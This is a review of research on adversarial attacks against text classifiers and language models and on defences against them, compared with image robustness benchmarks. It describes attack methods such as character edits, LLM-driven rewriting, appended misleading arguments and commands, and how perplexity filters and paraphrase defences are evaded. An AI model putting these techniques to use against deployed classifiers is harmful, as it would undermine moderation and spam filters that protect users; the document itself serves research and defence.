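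BERT gives every class a score, whereas a prompted model answers with a word, and the service may return only that word. The attacker then has to use a label-only method. Identical requests can also produce different answers, so a different label after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused the change.

A developer can instead fine-tune a large model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs class scores. An attacker with full access can then get class scores and gradients from the model, as with BERT.

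### Two studies of smaller models

Some papers about "large language models" still test models of BERT's size. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) compared BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, each with at most 250 million parameters. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 48 to 3 percent. BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, and TextFooler never succeeded against Flan-T5, which the paper describes as remarkable resilience.

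There is very little evidence for that resilience. The attack on RoBERTa covered at most seven correctly answered texts, and seven failures are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 35 percent. BERT's clean accuracy of 48 percent is worse than guessing between two labels, so something was probably wrong with the set-up. The paper also gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35 percent in one place and 20 percent in another. In Wang and Lin's much larger benchmark, TextFooler reduced undefended RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 to 7.80 percent.

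Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, also chose BERT as the victim for their classification tests, but they trained the attacker. A second copy of BERT proposes replacement tokens. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions and receives a reward:

reward = α · (fall in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) · (similarity to the original)

It then becomes more likely to propose tokens that earned high rewards. This reinforcement learning needs the victim's scores but not its gradients. To attack a new text, the program ranks the tokens by deletion and tries up to 40 proposals for each of the top three.

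The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy under attack on entailment tasks, followed by the average number of queries. The mismatched part of MNLI contains kinds of text that are not in the training data.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03; 13 | 0.90; 15 | 0.80; 16 |
| The same attack without training | 5.73; 18 | 3.00; 14 | 2.10; 32 |
| TextFooler | 4.00; 60 | 9.60; 78 | 8.3; 86 |
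| BERT-Attack | 5.73; 16 | 7.90; 19 | 7.00; 24 |

The query counts don't include training, which used the same kind of BERT classifier as the attack. Training also adds only a few points to the damage, most of which occurs without it.

A more serious problem is that the entailment experiments set α to 1, which removes similarity from the reward. The attack also does not check grammar. In one example, it replaces a full stop with the letter g, so that a sentence ends in "peopleg", and BERT's answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral". That edit does not change the meaning for a human reader, but an attack that can pick any token can also change which answer is correct, so the figures probably overstate how often BERT is wrong.

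### Rewording and arguing with Jev

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a newer kind of model from the company TypeSafe, in *JevAdvBench*. Jev reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing a reply. The benchmark has 862 questions from areas such as customer support and content moderation.

In most of the attacks, another language model proposes 24 edits at a time, and Jev's probabilities show which come closest to changing its answer. The next round builds on those results. An attack counts as a success only if Jev answered the original correctly, a review finds that the edits did not change the correct answer, and Jev gets the altered version wrong in at least two of three tries. Jev erred on 0.17 percent of repeated, unaltered requests.

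Hu and colleagues then gave the altered texts to eight open models of the same type, without a new search. The table shows how many correct answers each kind of change flipped, in percent:

| Change | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 24.1 | 6.7–12.7 |
| Synonyms | 9.1 | 3.2–10.4 |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 8.0 | 5.3–13.6 |
| New order of answer options | 2.4 | 0.0–4.9 |
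| Irrelevant background | 67.4 | 47.5–87.1 |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5 | 53.8–90.8 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 | 55.0–96.0 |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0 | 52.8–89.7 |

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that small edits have little effect on Jev holds for synonyms and paraphrases, but character edits flipped almost a quarter of the answers. Successful character attacks took a median of 578 queries, compared with 24 for added arguments, background and opinions. A service that limits queries would therefore stop many of the character attacks but few of those that add text.

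One test question was how many disposable virtual cards a customer can make per day. Jev kept choosing the correct category, "limit", with full confidence after character, word and sentence edits. But when the attacker appended an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev switched to "balance" with at least 96 percent confidence.

The method resembles Jia and Liang's misleading added sentences. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, because the argument contains none.

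The benchmark may overstate how well Jev withstands small edits. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently in ten runs. Three language models agreed with nearly all of these answers, so most are probably correct, but the selection favours questions that Jev already answers consistently, where small edits are least likely to change its answer.

The high rates for added text also call for caution. Language models judged whether each change had altered the correct answer, and they rejected 57 percent of the candidates with added background, often because the background turned out to be relevant. For a different attack, which adds nearly correct answer options, this review lowered the success rate from 38.4 to 8.3 percent, so any mistakes left in the review could affect the reported rates.

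### When a language model writes the attack

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite whole messages and report much higher attack success than Hu and colleagues found for paraphrases. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which were prompted to classify messages and returned only labels.

In the fuller version of the attack, DyDec, one model explains why the target model assigned its label. A second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third follows them, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the target model's label hasn't changed, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats for up to eight rounds. StaDec, a simpler version, uses fixed instructions without a separate analysis. With GPT-4o, DyDec cost about seven cents per text and StaDec about one and a half cents.

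The table gives success rates in percent, for DyDec and then StaDec:

| Task | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5; 74.0 | 51.5; 25.3 |
| Other spam | 61.3; 75.4 | 47.4; 44.1 |
| Hate speech | 98.9; 89.7 | 96.8; 92.0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0; 60.0 | 75.0; 75.0 |
| False news statements | 100; 100 | 65.5; 63.1 |

PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without this guidance, succeeded on at most 1.2 percent of the texts. The same kinds of edit flipped 8 to 24 percent of Jev's answers, so PromptAttack's low rate doesn't show that small edits have stopped working. The amount of searching probably explains much of the difference. When Hu and colleagues allowed only one proposal per text, edits to characters, words and sentences flipped 0.8 percent of a sample of Jev's answers, in line with PromptAttack's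 results.

One explanation for the gap between 8 percent for paraphrases of Jev's texts and up to 100 percent for DyDec is that DyDec's rewriting often changed what the texts meant. Sultana and colleagues inspected their rewritten texts and found that hateful and toxic messages had often become milder, spam often lacked its links and phone numbers, and some false news statements had gained fictional scenarios. A classifier that labels a softened insult harmless may be right. Hu and colleagues reworded only one passage at a time and discarded edits that changed the correct answer, so their lower figure is better evidence about paraphrases, although their tasks were different.

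The same problem affects the tests of defences. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing with GPT-4o restored most of the labels that TextFooler had flipped, but only 0 to 40 percent of those flipped by DyDec and StaDec. A paraphrase can't restore an insult that is no longer in the text. Perplexity filters set to flag 1 percent of ordinary texts missed at least 77 percent of the rewritten texts, because the rewritten texts were fluent.

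### Typing errors in newer models

Tests of more recent general-purpose models mostly add random errors to the text instead of searching for changes that fool the model, as an attacker would. They show how well a model handles careless typing, and a determined attacker could presumably cause more mistakes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one letter in 10 percent of the words. Replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tasks from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With extended reasoning, accuracy fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent.

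BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, is the task most like classification. GPT-5.4's accuracy on it fell from 88 to 77 percent without extended reasoning and from 89 to 70 percent with it. Swapping two adjacent letters lowered accuracy by only one point without reasoning and three points with it. Each score comes from 100 questions and has a margin of error of six to nine points, so BoolQ alone can't show that reasoning makes the drop larger. Oddly, Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, lost no accuracy on BoolQ under the same kinds of error.

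The cause seems to be how the model splits words into tokens. "Explains" may be a single familiar token, while "expkains" breaks into unusual pieces. In one experiment, conversational fillers such as "um" lengthened the text slightly more than the typing errors did but hardly affected accuracy. Spelling correction was unreliable. On BoolQ, it recovered 30 percent of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to neighbouring-key errors but slightly reduced accuracy after letter swaps. Asking the model to repair the text reduced accuracy from 73 to 13 percent, because the model rewrote the passage that the question was about.

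*Brittlebench* measured similar losses on six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful edit to characters or words lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by an average of 6.5. Rewording whole questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the current best models.

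### Does a larger model resist better?

Larger models were only slightly more robust in *Brittlebench*. Edits to characters or words lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 9.4 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter version by 7.1. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models, found that larger ones were not always more robust.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models withstand deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included recognising spam, rating film reviews and deciding which of two words is longer.

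The main attack in these experiments, GCG, appends ten tokens to the text and improves them one at a time. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to find promising swaps, but it then checks the actual loss before choosing one. It usually leaves a string of nonsense at the end of an otherwise unchanged text, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well models withstand synonym swaps.

On IMDB, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Without special training, larger models are therefore sometimes, but not always, more robust.

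Adversarial training was far more dependable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

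The protection depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. Models trained against tokens added at the end of a text also resisted a different attack that added tokens there. Larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens came 90 percent of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Jia and Liang had found a similar result when they moved their added sentence to the start of the paragraph.

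Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' costs. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly on a straight line, which means that

A ≈ c · D^s

where c and s are constants for a given model. For every model size in the spam experiment, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's cost by only 41 percent. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains ground when both sides double their spending.

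But larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of compute spent on defence. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from models with up to 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence, and a new attack could change the trend.

### Training on shifted embeddings

The defender's cost depends heavily on how it finds altered inputs. GCG takes thousands of runs of the model for a single text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, shifted the embeddings instead, as FreeLB and similar methods had done with small classifiers. For a prompt with tokens v_1 to v_n, the perturbation set contains every input of the form

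E(v_1) + δ_1, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, where ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

and E(v_i) is the embedding of token i. The program starts from the original prompt and takes ten steps towards a particular wrong answer ŷ:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇_δ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

It then trains the model to lower

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes the correct answer y more likely despite the shift, and the second makes ŷ less likely. The third uses ordinary prompts x_u with good answers y_u to keep the model useful. Without a safeguard like this, a model can learn to give the same stock reply to every prompt.

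Finding each altered input took 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for a method that trains on altered text. Over the whole training run, a variant without the third term needed about 299 times fewer passes. Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models to refuse harmful requests rather than to classify text, and found that the protection carried over to attacks that alter real text. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under shifted embeddings and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four points, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

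Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, partly explain why training with shifts that match no word would protect against changes to real words. For a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they prove an upper bound on the error under token attacks, and the bound falls as the training shifts get larger. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, so they add a penalty on those values to the training. The proof doesn't cover the networks that people use in practice.

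In another successor, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the altered examples that the model handles worst. A further successor, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), describes versions of adversarial training that shift the numbers in the model's middle layers, and proposes to reduce the computing resources such training needs by adjusting only a small set of parameters.

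Training on shifted embeddings doesn't always protect a model better than training on altered texts. *SecPO* (2026) describes six attempts to train Llama-3.1-8B to resist commands hidden in its input, all of which optimised ten extra embeddings per example. Attacks then succeeded 2.2 to 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent after training on a fixed set of altered texts. Xhonneux and colleagues instead shifted the embeddings of the prompt's own tokens, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But producing training examples with less compute is little help if ordinary altered texts protect the model better. Howe and colleagues suggest that shifting internal representations might tip the balance of compute in the defender's favour, but they leave the experiment to future work.

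## How far do text defences lag behind vision defences, and why?

Xhonneux and colleagues took the sign step and the limit ε in their training method from work on images, where researchers had used both for a decade. Many text defences borrow from vision in this way, so text has followed vision. How far behind it is depends on the measure. Text now has defences but no shared test for them, so nobody can say how far their results lag behind those in vision.

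### How many defences are there?

The 2019 survey's section on defence covers eleven works on text or other discrete data. Two concern malware, and only two concern sentiment or topic classifiers. One of the latter, by Miyato and colleagues, presents a method they did not intend as a defence.

Three years later, the tables in Goyal and colleagues' survey listed 79 different works. Of these, 45 use some form of adversarial training, 15 offer certificates, and most of the rest detect or correct altered text. About fifty include a test on at least one text classifier. The total of 79 is generous because it includes several datasets, a defence against poisoned training data and a method for keeping private information out of embeddings. The sevenfold increase also exaggerates the growth, because the earlier survey was mainly about attacks, whereas Goyal and colleagues looked only for defences.

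Researchers have continued to publish new defences, including TextShield in 2023, CERT-ED in 2024, PuRe in 2025 and GPS in 2026, so the 2019 description of a "handful of defences" is out of date.

Vision has more defences than text, but a fair count is hard to find. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) mentions over 3,000 papers on adversarial examples but doesn't separate defences from attacks. Its public ranking of defended image classifiers has since grown to 186 entries, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). These entries are trained models, and one paper can contribute several, so the 186 models can't be compared directly with the 79 works. Croce and colleagues built the ranking because, after thousands of papers, it was still unclear which defences worked.

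### Does text have anything like AutoAttack?

AutoAttack is the standard test for image defences. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and gives each one only the images whose predicted label the earlier attacks failed to change. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One raises the ordinary loss. The other raises a loss based on the gaps between class scores:

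DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 6 and the others score 2 and 1, the loss is −4/5, or −0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives −40/50, which is still −0.8. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the scores was enough to keep TextFooler from finding a text classifier's weaknesses. This loss is designed to resist this effect, but it needs at least three classes, so a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative would require a different formula.

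The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can break defences that only spoil the gradients. None of the four needs tuning, which removes a common source of error, because a poor step size can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of almost every model they tested.

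The RobustBench ranking fixes the other conditions. Most entries are for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3 percent of its range. The limit is 4/255 for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy. AutoAttack issues a warning when its result looks unreliable, and the organisers especially invite adaptive attacks in such cases on the RobustBench website.

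*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which introduces a new image defence, still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

TextAttack and OpenAttack are software libraries for text, comparable to Foolbox and CleverHans for images. Researchers using them choose the attack and settings themselves. The benchmarks by Li, Xu and colleagues and by Wang and Lin each compared many defences under common conditions, but the two used different datasets and limits.

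Goyal and colleagues also describe TCAB, a collection of more than 1.5 million altered texts produced by running twelve attacks on three classifiers for each of six datasets. It is useful for training detectors, but it tests a new defence only on texts altered to fool another model. Raina and colleagues found that such texts exposed far fewer errors than a direct attack with rescaled scores.

None of these resources combines fixed limits, independent testing and a ranking that outsiders can correct, which is the clearest gap between the two fields.

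Copying RobustBench's rules for text would not be simple, because they would exclude many of the best-performing defences. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every input, arguing that such designs often make attacks harder without making the model more robust. DNE, SAFER, RanMASK and PuRe all involve randomness. Robust encodings and the spelling recogniser replace words with discrete codes or other words, which cuts off the gradient. Rewriting a text with GPT-4o involves randomness and also cuts off the gradient.

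A text benchmark could probably relax the rule about gradients, because TextFooler and similar attacks don't use them. The rule about randomness would be harder to drop, because if a classifier gives the same text different labels on different runs, the organisers must first decide how many wrong labels count as a failure.

### Can the results be compared?

Bunzel analysed the RobustBench entries in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model under each limit, with accuracies in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy defended models lost on average, compared with an undefended network of identical design.

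| Test | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.60 | 75.28 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13 | 44.78 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80 | 62.12 | 8.52 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The ranking has no entries newer than that, so more recent defences may do better.

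SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 87.35 percent. That figure is proven, while the 75.28 percent for CIFAR-10 comes from testing. Comparing the two to judge whether text or vision is ahead is meaningless, mainly because the attackers have such different powers. The image attacker can shift every colour value in the picture at once, in any combination. SAFER's attacker can change every word, but only to an entry in the defender's own synonym table.

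Accuracies on different tasks are also hard to compare because random guessing gets 50 percent on film reviews, 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. Measured accuracy under attack further depends on how well the attack finds errors. AutoAttack probably comes fairly close to the true worst case for the models that RobustBench accepts, whereas TextFooler can miss most of a classifier's errors.

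Losses in clean accuracy are a little easier to compare. FreeLB++ slightly raised BERT's clean accuracy, which no image defence in the table comes close to doing on average. But among the text defences with the firmest guarantees, interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by about eight points on IMDB, and robust encodings lowered it by about ten points across six tasks. These losses are close to the average losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are only two cases, but they suggest that text defences that preserve clean accuracy may often provide only weak robustness.

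Researchers can also track progress in vision defences over time. In early 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model in the ranking had an accuracy under attack of 66.56 percent, and by 2024 the best model had reached 75.28 percent under the same limit. Text defences have no comparable series of results. FreeLB++ won the 2021 benchmark, but the 2025 benchmark left it out and used other datasets, so these studies don't show whether the best text defence of 2025 was better than the best of 2021.

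### One model with both kinds of input

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, allows a closer comparison. Its image and text encoders produce embeddings in a shared space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the nearest.

In one widely used model, text defences came about two years after image defences. Researchers began training the model's image encoder to resist attacks in 2023. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues were the first to do the same for its text encoder, in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025).

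Their method, LEAF, adapts an earlier one for images. It trains the encoder f_θ to give an altered caption nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f_CLIP gives the unaltered caption:

min_θ Σ_i max_{S'_i} ‖f_CLIP(S_i) − f_θ(S'_i)‖²

S_i is a caption, and S'_i can be any version of it within k character edits. The image method has the same form but uses pixel changes instead of character edits. Neither method needs labels, and a developer can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest of it.

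Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested four combinations of ordinary and robust encoders. The image attacker could change each colour value by 2/255, and the tests used two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The text attacker could edit one character of a news item. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, in percent:

| Robust image encoder | Robust text encoder | ImageNet photographs | AG News topics |
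|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 76.4 → 0.0 | 74.4 → 44.7 |
| Yes | No | 74.7 → 47.6 | 78.7 → 44.5 |
| No | Yes | 73.4 → 0.0 | 73.9 → 60.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 72.6 → 46.0 | 78.0 → 63.2 |

Defending one of CLIP's encoders did not protect the other. With only the image encoder defended, a single well-chosen typo could still mislead the model on about 43 percent of the news items it would otherwise get right. Developers also rely on the text encoder when they use CLIP to search for images and filter out unwanted ones. When an attacker changed two characters of a search query, the version with both encoders defended still ranked the right picture first 40.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.7 percent for ordinary CLIP.

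Under attack, the undefended model classified no photographs correctly but got 44.7 percent of the news items right. Even within one model, this gap reflects the limits chosen for each attack as much as the type of input, so it doesn't show that text is naturally safer. The image attacker adjusted the entire picture, while the text attacker changed one character. With four or more character edits, the ordinary encoder's accuracy on news also fell almost to zero.

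Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters a picture and its caption together.

### Which explanations hold up?

The best-supported explanation for the lag is that text researchers have no agreed perturbation set. Image researchers settled on a few norm limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Text researchers have no similar standard, although the choice of word list and filters more than doubled the success rate of Yoo and colleagues' attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call defining a valid set "a great challenge". They left word substitutions out of their study because these so often change the meaning, citing a rate of 56.5 percent for Hou and colleagues' attack.

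Training a text encoder against a badly chosen set of edits can make the model less accurate on clean inputs. When LEAF allowed any single-character edit during training, CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent, although the image encoder was unchanged. This is probably because one edit can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that must give both captions the same embedding can no longer tell the two classes apart. Forbidding edits that create a new English word prevented most of the loss. Image defences rarely face this problem when each pixel can change by at most 2/255.

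The nature of language only partly explains why text researchers have not agreed on a limit for attacks. Vision's limits are themselves an imperfect convention. Text researchers could have ranked defences under a similar shared limit, such as one character edit that creates no new word, or substitutions from one published synonym table.

Vision's earlier start explains the state of the field in 2019 better than it explains the present. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images in 2013, and Papernot and colleagues attacked a text classifier in 2016, so the survey covered three years of work on text. The two-year delay with CLIP fits this pattern. But if text were only three years behind, it should have had its own equivalent of AutoAttack by about 2023.

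Finding the worst change during training was an obstacle, but for character edits it now takes much less computation. Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used as a baseline, tests every position in a caption and then tries every character at the most promising ones. For a caption of 60 characters, an alphabet of 70 and 20 promising positions, this takes about 1,500 runs of the encoder. LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there. It needs 100 runs regardless of caption length, so a computer can process many captions together.

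| Attack used in training | Seconds per 128 captions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, 50 trials | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, 20 trials | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

In tests on classifying news topics, using a smaller CLIP model and one pass through the training data, LEAF with 50 trials was about 37 times faster than the full version of Charmer and scored less than half a point lower. Image researchers had already found a similar shortcut. They train with a few gradient steps and leave AutoAttack's slowest attacks for the final test.

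The search does have to be reasonably good. In another experiment, a single random edit per caption raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and 50 trials raised it by 18.7. Word substitutions are harder to search because a review has far more combinations of synonyms than a caption has single edits. Dong, Ji and colleagues found that training on carefully chosen combinations protected far better than training on random ones. The amount of searching required therefore still plausibly limits word-level defences.

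The evidence is mixed on whether text defences lag because they train on shifted embeddings that match no real text. This training helped a great deal on news topics but very little on short reviews. It protected chat models against altered prompts in one set of experiments, but did worse than training on ordinary altered texts in another. If the mismatch were decisive, the training should fail more consistently. No experiment has separated the effect of the mismatch from those of the dataset and the length of the search, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

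Defences in Li, Xu and colleagues' benchmark did clearly better when they knew the attacker's synonym list. Many detection and correction methods also target particular kinds of attack, with 11 of the 17 in Goyal and colleagues' table addressing synonym swaps, other word substitutions or misspellings. Goyal and colleagues ask for methods that make no assumption about the type of attack.

Image defences also depend on a known set of perturbations. RobustBench tests models under the kind of limit they were trained for, and a network that withstands pixel changes of up to 8/255 may still misclassify a rotated picture. People notice this dependence less in vision because researchers use the same limits. Reliance on synonym lists explains why text defences perform poorly when the attack changes, but it doesn't show that image defences generalise better.

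Weak standard attacks have, if anything, made the lag look smaller, because they miss errors that an exhaustive test would find, as HotFlip did with Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' network. It is harder to establish whether they also slow the field, but they plausibly do, since researchers who can't tell a real gain from a false one may build on the wrong method. Vision researchers had the same problem before AutoAttack.

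The move to large language models has the least support as a cause. Research on BERT-sized classifiers continues, with PuRe, GPS and several other recent defences. Image researchers have also turned to large language models. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) puts robust image encoders into a model that answers questions about pictures. Because the shift affects both fields, it can't by itself explain the gap between them. It may have drawn people away from text classifiers in particular, but none of these papers reports how many.

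### Does discreteness help the defender?

The discreteness of text, which most of these explanations treat as a difficulty for defenders, also makes attacks harder. Malik and colleagues write that images are "far more susceptible" to adversarial manipulation than text tokens, though they cite earlier work for this and don't measure it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) make the argument in more detail in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They studied strings of tokens that make chat models answer harmful requests, and tested simple defences such as perplexity filters and paraphrasing. The programs that search for these strings are slow and fairly weak, so a filter can be a serious obstacle to them.

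To get past a perplexity filter, an attacker must find real tokens that fool the text classifier and also keep the perplexity low, when the search already struggles to satisfy one condition. An attacker facing a comparable filter on images can add its score to the loss and follow the combined gradient. Jain and colleagues leave open whether better search programs would remove this advantage for text defences.

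Because text is discrete, a defender can also check some guarantees completely, and no equally simple check exists for photographs. Croce and colleagues note that when changes are limited by a norm, calculating a network's exact worst-case accuracy is NP-hard even with a single layer. If only one character of a news item can change, a computer can try every version, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher did for their LipsLev classifiers. Robust encodings reduce hundreds of millions of misspelt versions to a few inputs, which can then be checked.

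The argument is strongest for small edits and attacks that produce gibberish, and much weaker for fluent text, because an attacker who can write a persuasive paragraph has little need for a better search program. Perplexity filters missed most of the messages that Sultana and colleagues rewrote with language models, and the flawed arguments that misled Jev were ordinary sentences.

Filters also work on images if the attacker doesn't know about them. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to images before passing them to an undefended model. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The attacker knew the model's design, parameters and gradients, but not the transformations. Many tests of text filters, including those of FGWS and TextShield, also use an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Part of the apparent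 benefit of discreteness may therefore come from the attacker's lack of knowledge.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or random, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. If a step in a defence had no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate one. They handled random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

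Designers then began to test their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but this often wasn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers of all thirteen had attempted such tests. Croce and colleagues drew on this history when they wrote RobustBench's exclusion rules. They note that averaging over random draws sometimes fails to break a randomised defence that a better attack can break.

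Vision is ahead partly because its researchers know which ideas fail, while few text defences have faced comparable tests. Raina and colleagues' rescaling is one exception, and it removed most of the apparent gains it was tried on. PuRe and the rewriting methods have not yet been tested against an attacker who averages over their randomness or searches for changes that survive a paraphrase.

Vision's lead is also on a narrow problem, robustness to small norm-limited changes. Croce and colleagues describe this robustness as necessary but not sufficient, and list rotations and colour changes among the other changes under study. Even within the usual limits, the best CIFAR-10 model in the ranking gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, and the best ImageNet model gets 38 percent wrong.
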